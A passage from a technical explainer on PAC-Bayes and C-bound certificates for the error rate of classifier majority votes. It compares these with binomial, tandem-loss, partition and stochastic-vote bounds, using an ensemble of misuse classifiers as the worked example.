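A given reduction in correlation justifies more extra error when the correlation is already low. Cutting φ from 0.4 to 0.3 justifies only about a third of a percentage point, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0 justifies more than a full point. A developer who can reduce correlation only modestly should therefore give up very little accuracy to do so.

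These rates apply to the limit, and the true vote error can have a different break-even point. Suppose the correlated voters all share one outcome on a random 40% of examples and err independently on the rest. Their true vote error is then 0.80%, against 0.06% for the independent voters with a 4% error rate. The independent voters could each err on up to 9.8% of examples before their vote became less accurate than the correlated voters' vote. A developer who relied on the C-bound alone would therefore reject some sets of voters that are individually less accurate but independent enough to lower the true vote error.

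Giving up individual accuracy for more disagreement sometimes makes an ensemble worse. *Bagging* trains each member on a random resample of the training data, which makes the members more varied but gives each of them fewer distinct examples to learn from. Hauptvogel and Igel report that bagging reduced the performance of neural network ensembles in their experiments. They attribute this to a loss in the quality of the individual networks that the added randomness did not make up for.

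### When disagreement predicts a better vote

The quickest way to raise disagreement is to add a voter that guesses, but this also raises the C-bound and the true vote error. If a sixth voter that flips a fair coin joins the five independent voters with a 2% error rate, and all six are weighted equally, disagreement rises from 3.1% to 16.1%. R also rises from 2% to 10%, the C-bound from 1.7% to 5.7%, and the true vote error from 0.008% to 0.20%.

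A coin-flipping voter raises the C-bound at any positive weight because it adds variance to the margin but nothing to the mean, which increases the ratio of the variance to the squared mean. In this example, a sixth voter with independent errors lowers the bound only if its error rate is below about 4.3%.

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003), the most thorough early study of this problem, reached a similarly cautious conclusion after comparing ten diversity statistics, including disagreement and joint error. In one example, an ensemble has two classifiers that are always right and one that is always wrong, so its majority vote is always right. Another ensemble has one that is always right and two that are always wrong, so its vote is always wrong. Both have the same disagreement, and both get the maximum score on one of the other statistics, which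 is based on how evenly the votes split.

Their experiments show when diversity does predict a gain:

- They first simulated ensembles of three, five or nine voters with nearly equal accuracy and nearly equal dependence between pairs. Every measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.94, ignoring the sign, with the vote's improvement over its best member.
- They then listed all 563 ways in which three voters can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 objects. Accuracy was still equal, but the dependence could differ from pair to pair. For most measures, the correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to 0.52. In one case the voters' errors had a slightly negative average correlation, yet the vote was right on only 17 objects, one fewer than each voter.
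- Finally, they trained 14,700 teams of three classifiers on breast cancer data, with no control over accuracy or dependence. The correlations with the vote's improvement over its best member were between 0.17 and 0.38.

The simulated ensembles match the model with a single r and a single φ, in which disagreement and n_eff rise together. Real classifiers rarely fit this model as well. Shipp and Kuncheva also compared ten measures on two data sets, and found that only joint error and the variance of the share of voters that are right had a reasonable correlation with the accuracy of a majority vote. That variance equals the variance of W, so both measures are closely related to the quantities in the C-bound.

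More recent work with language models has found similar results. Kim formed every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three question-answering benchmarks. The majority vote beat the trio's best member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of trios. Trios that disagreed more tended to gain *less* from voting (rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.69), largely because they tended to have weaker members. When Kim adjusted for the best and average accuracy in each trio, lower joint error was associated with larger gains on two benchmarks, and the result on the third was uncertain. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) likewise attributes the weak link between diversity measures and gains partly to the measures' dependence on the members' accuracy.

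Kim's comparison with the best classifier in the ensemble is also stricter than the average-voter threshold. When the classifiers differ in accuracy, an ensemble can pass that threshold and still be less accurate than its best classifier, which the developer could have used alone.

Disagreement is easier to interpret when divided by the average error. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles had large relative gains when this ratio, d/R, was above 1 and small ones when it was below 1. A ratio of 1 is also the factor-two threshold, where the C-bound equals 2R. The tests included 25 copies of BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. The copies came from separate pre-training runs, and each received further training on the same seven language tasks. The ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting helped little.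 On the tasks with two labels, the C-bound would therefore have been above 2R.

Theisen and colleagues also prove tighter limits under a condition they call *competence*, which roughly requires the vote to be narrowly right at least as often as it is wrong by the same margin. With two labels, the vote error of a competent ensemble is at least R − d and at most the smaller of R and 2R − d. For five independent voters with a 2% error rate, the upper limit is 0.86%, about half of the C-bound. Most of the ensembles they tested were competent, although the BERT ensemble violated the condition slightly on two of the seven tasks.

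A shared blind spot can make an ensemble violate the competence condition. Suppose three of five classifiers all fail on the same 3.3% of traffic, and the other two are never wrong. The average error is 2%, but the majority vote errs on 3.3%, which exceeds the 2% limit that competence would imply. The C-bound of 4.8% and the factor-two bound of 4% both hold. A developer cannot tell from R and d alone whether an ensemble is competent, and so would have to establish competence separately to use the tighter limit.

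## How is the certificate computed from a finite sample?

For five voters, each with a 2% error rate and independent errors, the true values of R and d give a C-bound of 1.7%. If a developer estimates R and d from 10,000 labelled exchanges, the bound at 95% confidence is between 3.0% and 5.6%, depending on the method. It is higher because the sample may be unrepresentative and the developer may have used it to choose the voters' weights. A single PAC-Bayes inequality accounts for both possibilities.

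### The price of choosing weights

Choosing weights after seeing the results favours voters that were lucky. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2026) compares this to picking an archer for a competition based on one trial shot per archer. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by chance. Similarly, if a developer tests 100 classifiers and moves most of the weight to the one with the fewest errors, the observed R will probably be below the true R.

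PAC-Bayes theory measures how much choosing took place by comparing two sets of weights. The *prior*, P, is the weighting that the developer fixes before seeing the certification sample. The *posterior*, Q, is the weighting that the vote finally uses, and it may depend on the sample in any way. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over voters of Q(voter) × ln(Q(voter) / P(voter)).

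The KL divergence is zero if the developer keeps the prior weights. Suppose five voters start with 20% each. Changing the weights to 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.10. Moving all the weight to one voter gives the maximum, ln 5, or about 1.61. For 100 voters with equal prior weights, the maximum is ln 100, or about 4.6.

Seldin likens this to a restaurant that charges for the dishes a customer orders. Some older methods in learning theory are like a buffet with an entrance fee, because their bounds depend on how rich the whole set of candidate classifiers is, even if the developer selects little from it.

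The only condition on the prior is that it does not depend on the certification sample. It does not have to express a justified belief about which voters are good, because a badly chosen prior can make the limit looser but not false.

This lets a developer, for example, list the strict and loose readings of a three-grade classifier as two voters and choose between them after the test. The KL term penalizes that choice. The theorem would not cover changing a classifier's threshold to a value that was not on the list.

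### The theorem and its proof

Germain and colleagues credit David McAllester with the first PAC-Bayes theorem, in 1999. The version they use, which goes back to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, compares the observed and the true error rate through a second divergence, written in lower case:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. It is zero when q = p and grows as q and p move apart.

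Let m be the number of labelled examples, R_obs the average voter error on them, and δ the permitted probability of failure (0.05 for 95% confidence). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following inequality holds for every posterior Q at once:

kl(R_obs‖R) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ)) / m.

The quantity ξ(m) depends only on the sample size and lies between √m and 2√m. For 10,000 examples it is about 126.

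The proof has four steps.

1. For each voter, let φ be m times the kl between its error rate on the sample and its true error rate. A large φ means that the sample misrepresents this voter.
2. Let Z be the average of e^φ over voters drawn from the prior. Then for every Q, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln Z. This is the *change of measure* inequality. To derive it, write φ as ln(Q/P) + ln(e^φ × P/Q) and average under Q. The first term averages to KL(Q‖P). The second averages to at most ln Z, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average.
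3. Z depends on the sample but not on Q, and its mean over all possible samples is at most ξ(m). By Markov's inequality, Z exceeds ξ(m)/δ with probability at most δ.
4. The kl between two averages is at most the average of the kl values, so m × kl(R_obs‖R) is at most the average of φ under Q. Dividing by m gives the theorem.

Only step 3 involves probability, and it concerns a single random number. The developer can therefore try a thousand weightings on the same sample and report the lowest limit without further correction.

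In step 3, the mean of Z is at most ξ(m) only if the examples are independent draws from the relevant distribution and the prior was fixed without looking at them. The voters may depend on each other in any way, because the proof treats them one at a time and then averages over them.

To turn the inequality into a limit, the developer finds the largest r at which kl(R_obs‖r) does not exceed the right-hand side. A computer can do this quickly by repeatedly halving an interval, though no formula gives r directly. With R_obs = 2%, m = 10,000 and KL = 0, the right-hand side is 0.00078 and r is 2.6%.

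A simpler version of the theorem adds the square root of half the right-hand side to R_obs, as in Hoeffding's inequality, and gives 4.0%. The kl version is tighter here because it takes into account that an error rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. For accurate classifiers, the difference is large enough that a developer should always use the kl version.

### From the average voter to the vote

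The theorem bounds R, the error rate of a randomly drawn voter. Bounding the majority vote's error rate takes one more step, and Germain and colleagues give several ways to do it.

**PAC-Bound 0** doubles the limit on R. This is the factor-two bound with an allowance for sampling error.

**PAC-Bound 1** substitutes an upper limit on R and a lower limit on d into the C-bound. Each limit fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

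The limit on d comes from applying the theorem to pairs of voters. A pair "errs" on an example if its two members disagree. The prior probability of drawing a pair is the product of its members' prior weights, and the same goes for the posterior. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each member contributes its own ln(Q/P), and the KL divergence between the two distributions over pairs is 2 KL(Q‖P). Shifting weight away from the prior therefore increases the KL term twice as much in the estimate of disagreement as in the estimate of R.

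**PAC-Bound 1'** estimates d from unlabelled examples, which can be far more numerous than the labelled ones.

**PAC-Bound 2** bounds the disagreement d and the joint error e together. It uses a version of the theorem for three outcomes (disagreement, joint error and joint success), whose right-hand side becomes (2 KL(Q‖P) + ln((ξ(m) + m)/δ)) / m. This defines an egg-shaped region of plausible values of d and e around the observed ones. The certificate is the highest C-bound over the pairs in that region that some set of voters could produce. A variant, **PAC-Bound 2'**, removes part of the region by also bounding e separately.

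Germain and colleagues illustrate PAC-Bounds 0, 2 and 2' with invented numbers: m = 1,000, KL = 5, observed R = 0.30, observed d = 0.40 and 95% confidence. The true R is then at most 0.373, and doubling this gives 0.746. The table's other two rows follow from the same formulas.

| Bound | Limit on the vote error |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bound 0 | 0.746 |
| PAC-Bound 1 | 0.83 |
| PAC-Bound 1', if unlabelled data fix d at 0.40 exactly | 0.69 |
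| PAC-Bound 2 | 0.679 |
| PAC-Bound 2' | 0.660 |

If the observed values were exact, the factor-two bound would be 0.60 and the C-bound only 0.20. Sampling error therefore loosens the C-bound far more than it loosens the factor-two bound. This is because the C-bound depends on the fraction (1 − 2R)² / (1 − 2d), which here is 0.16/0.20. Both numbers are small, so a modest error in R or d changes their ratio a lot.

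The same effect appears when weak voters accumulate. In one experiment, Germain and colleagues ran AdaBoost for 60 rounds on half of the mushroom data, again with decision stumps, and computed the bounds after each round. PAC-Bound 1 was generally tighter than PAC-Bound 0, PAC-Bound 2 was substantially tighter than both, and PAC-Bound 1' was the tightest. (For PAC-Bound 1' they simulated a large unlabelled sample by using the disagreement on the test half with no allowance for error, which makes the bound look somewhat better than it should.) After eight rounds every certificate began to worsen, although the C-bound on the training data kept falling, because AdaBoost was building votes with very small average margins and the allowance for sampling error was large compared with those margins.

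Accurate misuse classifiers largely avoid this problem. With R = 2% and d = 3.14%, the fraction is 0.92/0.94, and small errors in either number change it only slightly. But the certified error rate is also much lower, so an increase of a few percentage points still matters.

### A worked certificate for five classifiers

Suppose a developer has five misuse classifiers and wants a 95% certificate for their equally weighted vote. The procedure would be as follows.

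1. Freeze the classifiers, including their thresholds, and set the prior to 20% each.
2. Draw 10,000 exchanges at random from the product's traffic and label them.
3. Run all five classifiers on every exchange and compute the observed R and d.
4. Keep the equal weights, so that KL = 0, and calculate the limit.

Suppose R = 2% and d = 3.14% on the sample, as expected from five voters with independent errors. Exactly one voter is wrong on about 922 exchanges, two on about 38, and three on about 1.

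PAC-Bound 0 gives 5.2% and PAC-Bound 1 gives 5.6%, so measuring disagreement has made the certificate worse. PAC-Bound 1 must allow for a true R as high as 2.63% and a true d as low as 2.47%. These cautious estimates fail the factor-two threshold, although the observed values pass it.

Adding a million unlabelled exchanges from the same traffic raises the lower limit on d from 2.47% to 3.06%, which brings PAC-Bound 1' to 4.4%. More unlabelled data would hardly help, since even knowing d exactly would only bring the bound to about 4.3%. The rest of the excess over 1.7% comes from uncertainty about R, which only labelled data can reduce.

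PAC-Bound 2 gives 3.3% from the 10,000 labelled exchanges alone, and PAC-Bound 2' gives 3.0%. Both improve greatly on PAC-Bound 1, which combines the worst case for R with the worst case for d. Those values, 2.63% and 2.47%, would imply a joint error of 1.4%, more than three times the 0.43% in the sample. PAC-Bound 2 excludes such combinations and allows a joint error of at most about 0.84%. Seldin points out that estimates of a joint error can converge faster than estimates of disagreement. Joint error is close to zero in a good ensemble, and the kl inequality is tightest near zero.

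The ranking of the bounds depends on the sample size. The next table holds the observed R and d fixed and varies the number of labelled examples. PAC-Bound 1' uses a million unlabelled examples in every row except the last.

| Labelled examples | PAC-Bound 0 | PAC-Bound 1 | PAC-Bound 1' | PAC-Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 13.6% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
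| 100,000 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| No sampling error | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

With 1,000 labels, a developer would do best to ignore disagreement. With 10,000, using disagreement helps, but only through PAC-Bound 2 or with unlabelled data. With 100,000, every version of the C-bound gives a lower limit than the factor-two bound. A developer should choose the formula before seeing the results, or split δ among the formulas, because picking the lowest of several 95% limits afterwards lowers the confidence level.

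If the developer of a small ensemble commits to equal weights in advance, the bound need not hold for every posterior, so a classical inequality for a single average can replace ln(ξ(m)/δ) with ln(1/δ). This lowers PAC-Bound 0 from 5.2% to 4.7% and PAC-Bound 1 from 5.6% to 4.2%, making PAC-Bound 1 the smaller of the two. When there are few voters, the freedom to choose weights loosens the bound only slightly. With five voters, even the largest possible KL would raise PAC-Bound 2 only from 3.3% to 3.6% if R and d stayed the same.

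All of these certificates remain far above the error rate observed in the sample, where the vote was wrong on only about one exchange in 10,000. None of the bounds in the table uses the count of the vote's errors.

### Choosing weights with MinCq

Because the theorem covers every posterior, the developer can look for weights that make the limit low. Germain and colleagues do this with MinCq, an algorithm that searches for the vote with the smallest C-bound on the sample.

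Directly minimising the C-bound fails for two reasons. The weights overfit the sample, and the search drifts towards votes whose margins are almost zero. Since the C-bound doesn't depend on the overall size of the margins, it doesn't penalise this drift, and the computation ends up dividing one tiny number by another.

MinCq solves the second problem by fixing the mean margin at a chosen value, μ. With the mean fixed, the C-bound is smallest when the second moment is smallest. The second moment is quadratic in the weights and the mean is linear, so the search is a *quadratic program*, a standard type of problem that existing software solves reliably.

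MinCq restricts the weights to limit overfitting. It pairs each of the n voters with its opposite, a voter that always gives the other label, and requires each pair to hold exactly 1/n of the total weight. If a voter has weight q, its opposite has weight 1/n − q, and the pair's net influence is 2q − 1/n. No voter can dominate, and a voter with q = 1/(2n) has no influence. Germain and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes no majority vote, because rescaling can make any set of weights satisfy it. They also prove PAC-Bound 3, a version of the certificate for such weights that has no KL term.

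The program needs only each voter's accuracy minus its error rate and each pair's rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement, all measured on the sample. In the earlier ten-prompt example, the three voters are equally accurate, but A and B share an error on prompt 2. For a small enough μ, MinCq gives A, B and C influence in the proportions 2 : 2 : 3. This reduces the C-bound from 0.352 to 0.337 because the margin varies less from prompt to prompt. The vote's labels do not change, since any two voters still outweigh the third.

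MinCq performed well as a learning method. Germain and colleagues compared it with AdaBoost, using decision stumps as voters in both, and with the support vector machine, a standard classifier that can be written as a weighted vote.

- On 45 tasks of telling two handwritten digits apart, the estimated probability that MinCq is the better method was 99% against AdaBoost and 88% against the support vector machine.
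- On 31 standard data sets, the corresponding figures were 48% and 54%, so there was no clear difference.
- On four sets of Amazon reviews, MinCq matched or slightly beat the support vector machine each time, but four data sets are too few to establish an advantage.

In all of these experiments, the certificates were too close to 1 to be useful, because the voters were weak and cross-validation chose values of μ around 0.0001. At values this small, the allowance for sampling error is much larger than the margin.

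Stronger voters solved much of this problem. In another experiment on the mushroom data, Germain and colleagues built 100 decision trees from 500 examples and used 4,062 others to choose the weights. With larger values of μ, PAC-Bounds 2 and 2' fell below 0.2. The vote's error on the remaining examples was below 0.001, so at its loosest the certificate was still at least a hundred times higher than the error, but it was no longer vacuous. Misuse classifiers are more like these trees than like stumps.

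### Minimising the certificate itself

MinCq minimises the C-bound on the sample, and the developer computes the certificate afterwards. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* instead presents algorithms that minimise the certificate itself, including its KL term and its allowance for sampling error. These algorithms are called self-bounding because they return a vote together with a valid bound on its error.

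The paper presents three such algorithms. Algorithm 1 minimises a version of PAC-Bound 1 that uses the simpler square-root inequality, and Algorithm 2 minimises PAC-Bound 1 with the kl inequality. Algorithm 3 minimises PAC-Bound 2. At each step, it finds the worst plausible combination of d and e, then adjusts the weights to lower the limit for that combination. All three use gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to lower the limit. They also add a penalty that keeps the estimate of R below one half, because above that value the limit is always 1 and small changes to the weights don't lower it.

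The experiments covered 16 binary classification data sets. For each, they used half of the training data to build 100 decision trees and the other half to choose the trees' weights and compute the certificate at 95% confidence, with a uniform prior over the trees. They estimated each weighted vote's actual error on a separate test set.

The researchers ran four other methods for comparison. MinCq and CB-Boost minimise the C-bound on the sample, and their certificates come from the formula behind Algorithm 3. The third minimises a certificate based on 4e, and the fourth minimises PAC-Bound 0. The table shows averages over the 16 data sets.

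| Method | What it minimises | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | PAC-Bound 1, square-root version | 6.2% | 52.6% |
| Algorithm 2 | PAC-Bound 1 | 6.5% | 43.4% |
| Algorithm 3 | PAC-Bound 2 | 5.9% | 37.8% |
| CB-Boost | C-bound on the sample | 6.1% | 40.5% |
| MinCq | C-bound on the sample | 7.8% | 92.5% |
| 4e method | certificate based on 4e | 5.9% | 39.3% |
| Factor-two method | PAC-Bound 0 | 8.3% | 31.3% |

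Algorithm 3 gave a lower certificate than Algorithms 1 and 2 on every data set, which agrees with the worked example. Its advantage over CB-Boost is small, so most of the benefit seems to come from using PAC-Bound 2 rather than from minimising it directly. MinCq did poorly partly because the researchers gave it only 400 examples on the larger data sets to limit computing time.

Minimising PAC-Bound 0 gives the lowest average certificate but the highest average test error. It rewards only low individual error, so it tends to move weight to the best few trees and lose the benefit of combining many. A developer who chose between votes by their certificates alone would often have picked the less accurate one.

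The comparison also depends on sample size, which the averages don't show. The factor-two method had the lower certificate on 11 of the 16 data sets, and Algorithm 3 had the lower one on the other five, all large image data sets. For distinguishing the digits 4 and 9, for example, Algorithm 3 had a certificate of 11.0% and a test error of 1.6%, compared with 14.8% and 6.3% for the factor-two method. On a small heart disease data set, both methods had a test error of 25.0%, but the certificate was 95.5% for Algorithm 3 and 78.7% for the factor-two method.

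For a few misuse classifiers with similar accuracy, optimising the weights would probably change the certificate less than collecting more labels. In the worked example, increasing the labelled exchanges from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers PAC-Bound 2 from 3.3% to 2.2%. No choice of weights could improve on equal ones there, because the five voters have the same error rate and every pair disagrees equally often.

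## When is another certificate tighter?

A C-bound certificate bounds the vote's error rate indirectly, using estimates of how often the voters err and disagree. If the weights are already fixed, a developer can count the vote's own errors instead. In the worked example with five classifiers, the vote was wrong on about one of 10,000 labelled exchanges. Counting errors directly limits its error rate to 0.047% at 95% confidence, whereas the C-bound certificates range from 3.0% to 5.6%.

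### Counting the vote's own errors

A frozen ensemble is a single classifier, so its number of errors on m independent examples follows a binomial distribution. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson used this to derive an exact upper limit on the error rate, which is the rate at which a sample would contain so few errors only 5% of the time. If the ensemble made no errors, the limit p solves (1 − p)^m = 0.05, so it is roughly 3/m.

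The next table uses the number of errors that a vote with a true error rate of 0.008% would typically make.

| Labelled examples | Errors of the vote | Binomial limit | PAC-Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.047% | 3.3% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 0.014% | 2.2% |

More labels cannot close the gap, because the C-bound is 1.7% here even without sampling error. If the vote makes no errors on a test of just 178 exchanges, that test certifies an error rate below 1.7%.

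For any fixed vote, not only the one in this example, PAC-Bounds 0, 1, 2 and 2' are never lower than the binomial limit from the same labelled sample. Suppose the binomial limit is p. By giving extra weight to exchanges on which the vote is wrong, we can describe a stream of traffic that has a vote error of p and is not ruled out by the sample. The PAC-Bounds allow for at least as much sampling error as the binomial limit, so they must cover this stream too, and a valid limit that covers it must be at least p.

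The binomial limit needs independent, correctly labelled examples from the right distribution, just as the C-bound certificate does. It also requires the developer to fix the weights before the test.

### Does the C-bound offer anything in return?

A PAC-Bayes certificate holds for every weighting at once, so the developer may choose the weights after seeing the results. The binomial limit also allows this for a list of K candidate weightings, if the developer divides the permitted 5% probability of failure by K and computes each limit at that stricter level. The probability that any of the K limits fails is then at most 5%, because it cannot exceed the sum of their individual failure probabilities (a *union bound*).

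| Candidate weightings | Limit if the chosen vote makes one error in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047% |
| 10 | 0.074% |
| 81 | 0.098% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20% |

The row for 81 candidates covers every possible weighting of five classifiers, except those that can tie. Weights affect the label only by determining which groups of classifiers can outvote the rest, and five classifiers allow only 81 distinct voting rules. For example, weights of 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15% always produce the same label as equal weights, because any three classifiers still outweigh the other two. For an ensemble of this size, certifying all 81 candidates therefore gives the same freedom to choose weights as the C-bound, with a certified error rate about a thirtieth as high.

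The number of different votes grows so fast with the number of voters that, for 100 voters, a union bound over all possible votes would give a limit near one half even if the chosen vote made no errors on 10,000 examples. The developer can instead choose the weights on half of the sample and count errors on the other half. One error in those 5,000 examples gives a limit of 0.095%.

The C-bound can also use unlabelled data, but this does not make it competitive in the worked example, where PAC-Bound 1' stays at about 4.3% even if the disagreement is known exactly. Unlabelled data are more useful for monitoring. Disagreement cannot exceed 2R(1 − R), so if it rose from 3.1% to 10% on live traffic, the average voter error R would have to be at least 5.3%. The developer would know, without labelling anything, that the test no longer represented the traffic. A fall in disagreement would be harder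 to interpret, because the voters might be making errors on the same inputs.

The remaining argument for the C-bound is that it helps explain whether a vote is accurate because its members are accurate or because their errors rarely overlap, which an error count doesn't show. But a developer can calculate R, d and the C-bound as diagnostics and still certify the vote with the binomial limit. If the diagnostics lead the developer to an ensemble that was not on the list of candidates, the new ensemble needs a fresh sample.

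### The tandem-loss bound

PAC-Bayes researchers have developed several other certificates, partly because the C-bound is hard to estimate. In 2020, Masegosa and colleagues proposed certifying 4e instead, where e is the joint error, which they call the tandem loss. The certificate covers a fixed vote and holds for every weighting at once. It needs an upper limit only on e.

In the worked example, the tandem-loss certificate is 3.0%, about the same as the best C-bound certificate. With 1,000 labels it is 6.7%, lower than both PAC-Bound 0 (8.1%) and PAC-Bound 2 (8.4%). With 100,000 labels it is 2.1%. The C-bound is lower than 4e when both are known exactly, but the tandem loss is easier to estimate, and here that makes up for the difference.

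Masegosa and colleagues tested the certificate on random forests of 100 equally weighted trees. They trained each tree on a random resample of the data. Each resample left out about a third of the examples, which they used to estimate that tree's errors, so the method needs no separate test set. They still set aside 20% of each data set to measure the vote's actual error.

The next table shows their averages over 50 runs for the seven tasks with two labels. The C-bound column gives the lowest of three versions. The binomial column is calculated from the average test error and the size of the test set.

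| Data set | Test error | Binomial limit | Factor-two | C-bound | Tandem loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.9% | 17.7% | 45.2% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| COD-RNA | 4.0% | 4.3% | 18.7% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| Mushroom | 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Phishing | 2.9% | 3.6% | 13.6% | 19.1% | 17.4% |
| SVMGuide1 | 3.1% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 26.9% | 28.2% |
| Splice | 3.0% | 4.4% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 43.7% |
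| w1a | 1.1% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 6.6% |

The tandem-loss certificate beat every version of the C-bound on four of the seven tasks, but the factor-two certificate was the lowest of the PAC-Bayes bounds on five. One reason the tandem-loss certificate did not do better is that only about a ninth of the training examples were left out of both resamples for any two trees, which left few examples for estimating joint errors. When the researchers halved the size of each resample, this share rose to about a third. The tandem-loss certificate then beat every version of the C-bound on all seven tasks and beat the factor-two certificate on three.

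The binomial limit is the lowest in every row, although it uses only a fifth of the data. The PAC-Bayes certificates allow a developer to train on all the labelled data, but this matters little to one who buys or downloads finished misuse classifiers and labels exchanges only to test them.

The choice of certificate also affects the weights. On COD-RNA, minimising the factor-two certificate raised the test error from 4.0% to 7.2%, again by concentrating the weight on a few trees. Minimising the tandem-loss certificate left the error at 4.0%.

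A variant of the certificate replaces the joint error with R − d/2 and estimates d from unlabelled data. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect this to help only when the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones (100 million for 10,000 labels). The rule seems too strict for forests, since in their experiments the variant already had an advantage with 19 unlabelled examples for each labelled one.

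### Adding an adjustable offset

Wu and colleagues derive the C-bound from a formula with an offset, μ. The formula gives 4e at μ = 0 and the C-bound at the best μ. In 2021, they turned it into a certificate for a fixed vote. Unlike the C-bound, the certificate has no estimated quantity in its denominator, so a small error in R or e cannot greatly inflate the result. The guarantee holds for all values of μ at once, so the developer can choose μ after seeing the data.

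The experiments compared the offset certificate with the tandem-loss certificate, but not with the C-bound. For random forests, the two gave similar limits. For ensembles that mixed five types of classifier, such as decision trees and logistic regression, the offset certificate usually gave a lower limit. These mixed ensembles resemble a set of separately built misuse classifiers more closely than a random forest does, because their members differ more in accuracy.

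Wu and colleagues also tried a version that accounts for how much the estimated quantity varies from example to example. It often produced more accurate forests, but its limits were usually looser than the tandem-loss limits, mainly because it requires a union bound over its own settings, which loosens them.

In the worked example, the offset μ makes almost no difference. With 10,000 labels, after allowing for sampling error, the best μ is practically zero and the limit is again 3.0%.

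### Using the gaps between possible vote totals

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes*, start from an identity. Let c be the average weight of the wrong voters on examples where the vote is wrong, and b the same average where the vote is right. Then R = c × vote error + b × (1 − vote error), and therefore

vote error = (R − b) / (c − b).

In the worst case, b is 0 and c is one half, which gives the factor-two bound. But c is often larger. When three equally weighted voters produce a wrong vote, at least two of them are wrong, so c is at least two thirds and the vote error is at most 1.5R. For five equally weighted voters, the limit is 1.67R, which lowers the factor-two certificate in the worked example from 5.2% to 4.3% with no additional data.

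For unequal weights, Leblanc and Germain split the voters into two groups as evenly as possible by weight. The heavier group's weight is the smallest possible value of c. They call the resulting bound the *partition bound*. It certifies a fixed vote and lets the developer learn the weights from the sample.

With dozens of learned weights, some split is usually almost exactly even, and the advantage over the factor-two bound disappears. Leblanc and Germain therefore adjust the weights after training to avoid even splits, for example by setting the smallest weights to zero. This can lower the bound while making the vote less accurate. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their method gave a bound of 23.6% and a test error of 22.6%, while the factor-two method gave a bound of 26.9% and a test error of only 8.0%.

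### Certifying a randomly drawn vote

The C-bound certificate starts from a randomly drawn voter and uses a loose inequality to bound the error of the majority vote. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* avoids this step by drawing a whole set of voting weights at random. Its certificate bounds the average error of the resulting majority votes, using those votes' own errors on the sample.

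The weights come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces random positive weights that add up to one. Each voter has a parameter, and voters with larger parameters tend to receive more weight. On a given example, the total weight of the wrong voters follows a beta distribution, so the probability that a randomly weighted vote is wrong has an exact formula. Suppose two of five classifiers are wrong, so an equally weighted vote is right. If all five parameters are 1, a randomly weighted vote is wrong 31% of the time, but if they are all 10, the weights vary less and it is wrong about 8% of the time.

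In a toy problem with two classes arranged as interlocking half-circles, minimising the C-bound or tandem-loss certificate put the weight on a few decision stumps and separated the classes poorly. The stochastic vote used many more stumps and separated the classes better. However, it draws new weights for every prediction, so the same prompt may pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

Bastian and colleagues removed this drawback in September 2026. They draw the weights once and then keep them, and certify the single vote that results. Such a guarantee is called *disintegrated*, because it applies to one draw instead of an average over draws. In one version, the allowance for sampling error is

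(ln(Q/P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

where Q and P are the probability densities of the drawn weights under the learned distribution and under the distribution fixed in advance. The more learning has favoured the drawn weights, the larger the allowance. The 95% confidence covers the random draw as well as the sample, so a developer may not keep redrawing until the limit looks good.

If the drawn vote made one error on 10,000 exchanges and learning had not made its weights more likely, the limit would be 0.12%. If learning had made them 22,000 times as likely, the limit would be 0.22%. Both are far closer to the binomial limit than to the C-bound certificates.

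The tests covered 15 data sets. On the nine with two labels, the voters were decision stumps fixed in advance. On the remaining six, the researchers trained forests on each half of the data and certified them on the other half, so the certificate covered the average error of two votes. Certifying one vote drawn from the two, instead of the average, raised the limit only slightly, from 15.9% to 16.0% on MNIST.

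### How the limits compare on the same tasks

Bastian and colleagues left out the C-bound because existing methods for minimising it handle only two labels and do not scale well to large data sets. Leblanc and Germain included it, using the algorithm that minimises PAC-Bound 2. Both papers used decision stumps with ten thresholds per feature, and their factor-two limits agree closely on six of the seven tasks they share, so their results can be roughly compared. The last two columns come from Bastian and colleagues and the others from Leblanc and Germain.

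| Task | C-bound | Factor-two | Tandem loss | Partition | Stochastic vote | One drawn vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.5% | 46.9% | 52.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% | 26.8% |
| COD-RNA | 63.7% | 40.2% | 47.4% | 24.7% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| Haberman | 100% | 75.2% | over 100% | 37.8% | 42.2% | 51.5% |
| Mushroom | 22.0% | 12.2% | 20.6% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Phishing | 37.1% | 25.8% | 33.6% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
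| SVMGuide1 | 29.2% | 17.4% | 28.2% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 94.8% | 75.9% | 100% | 69.8% | 42.7% | 45.6% |

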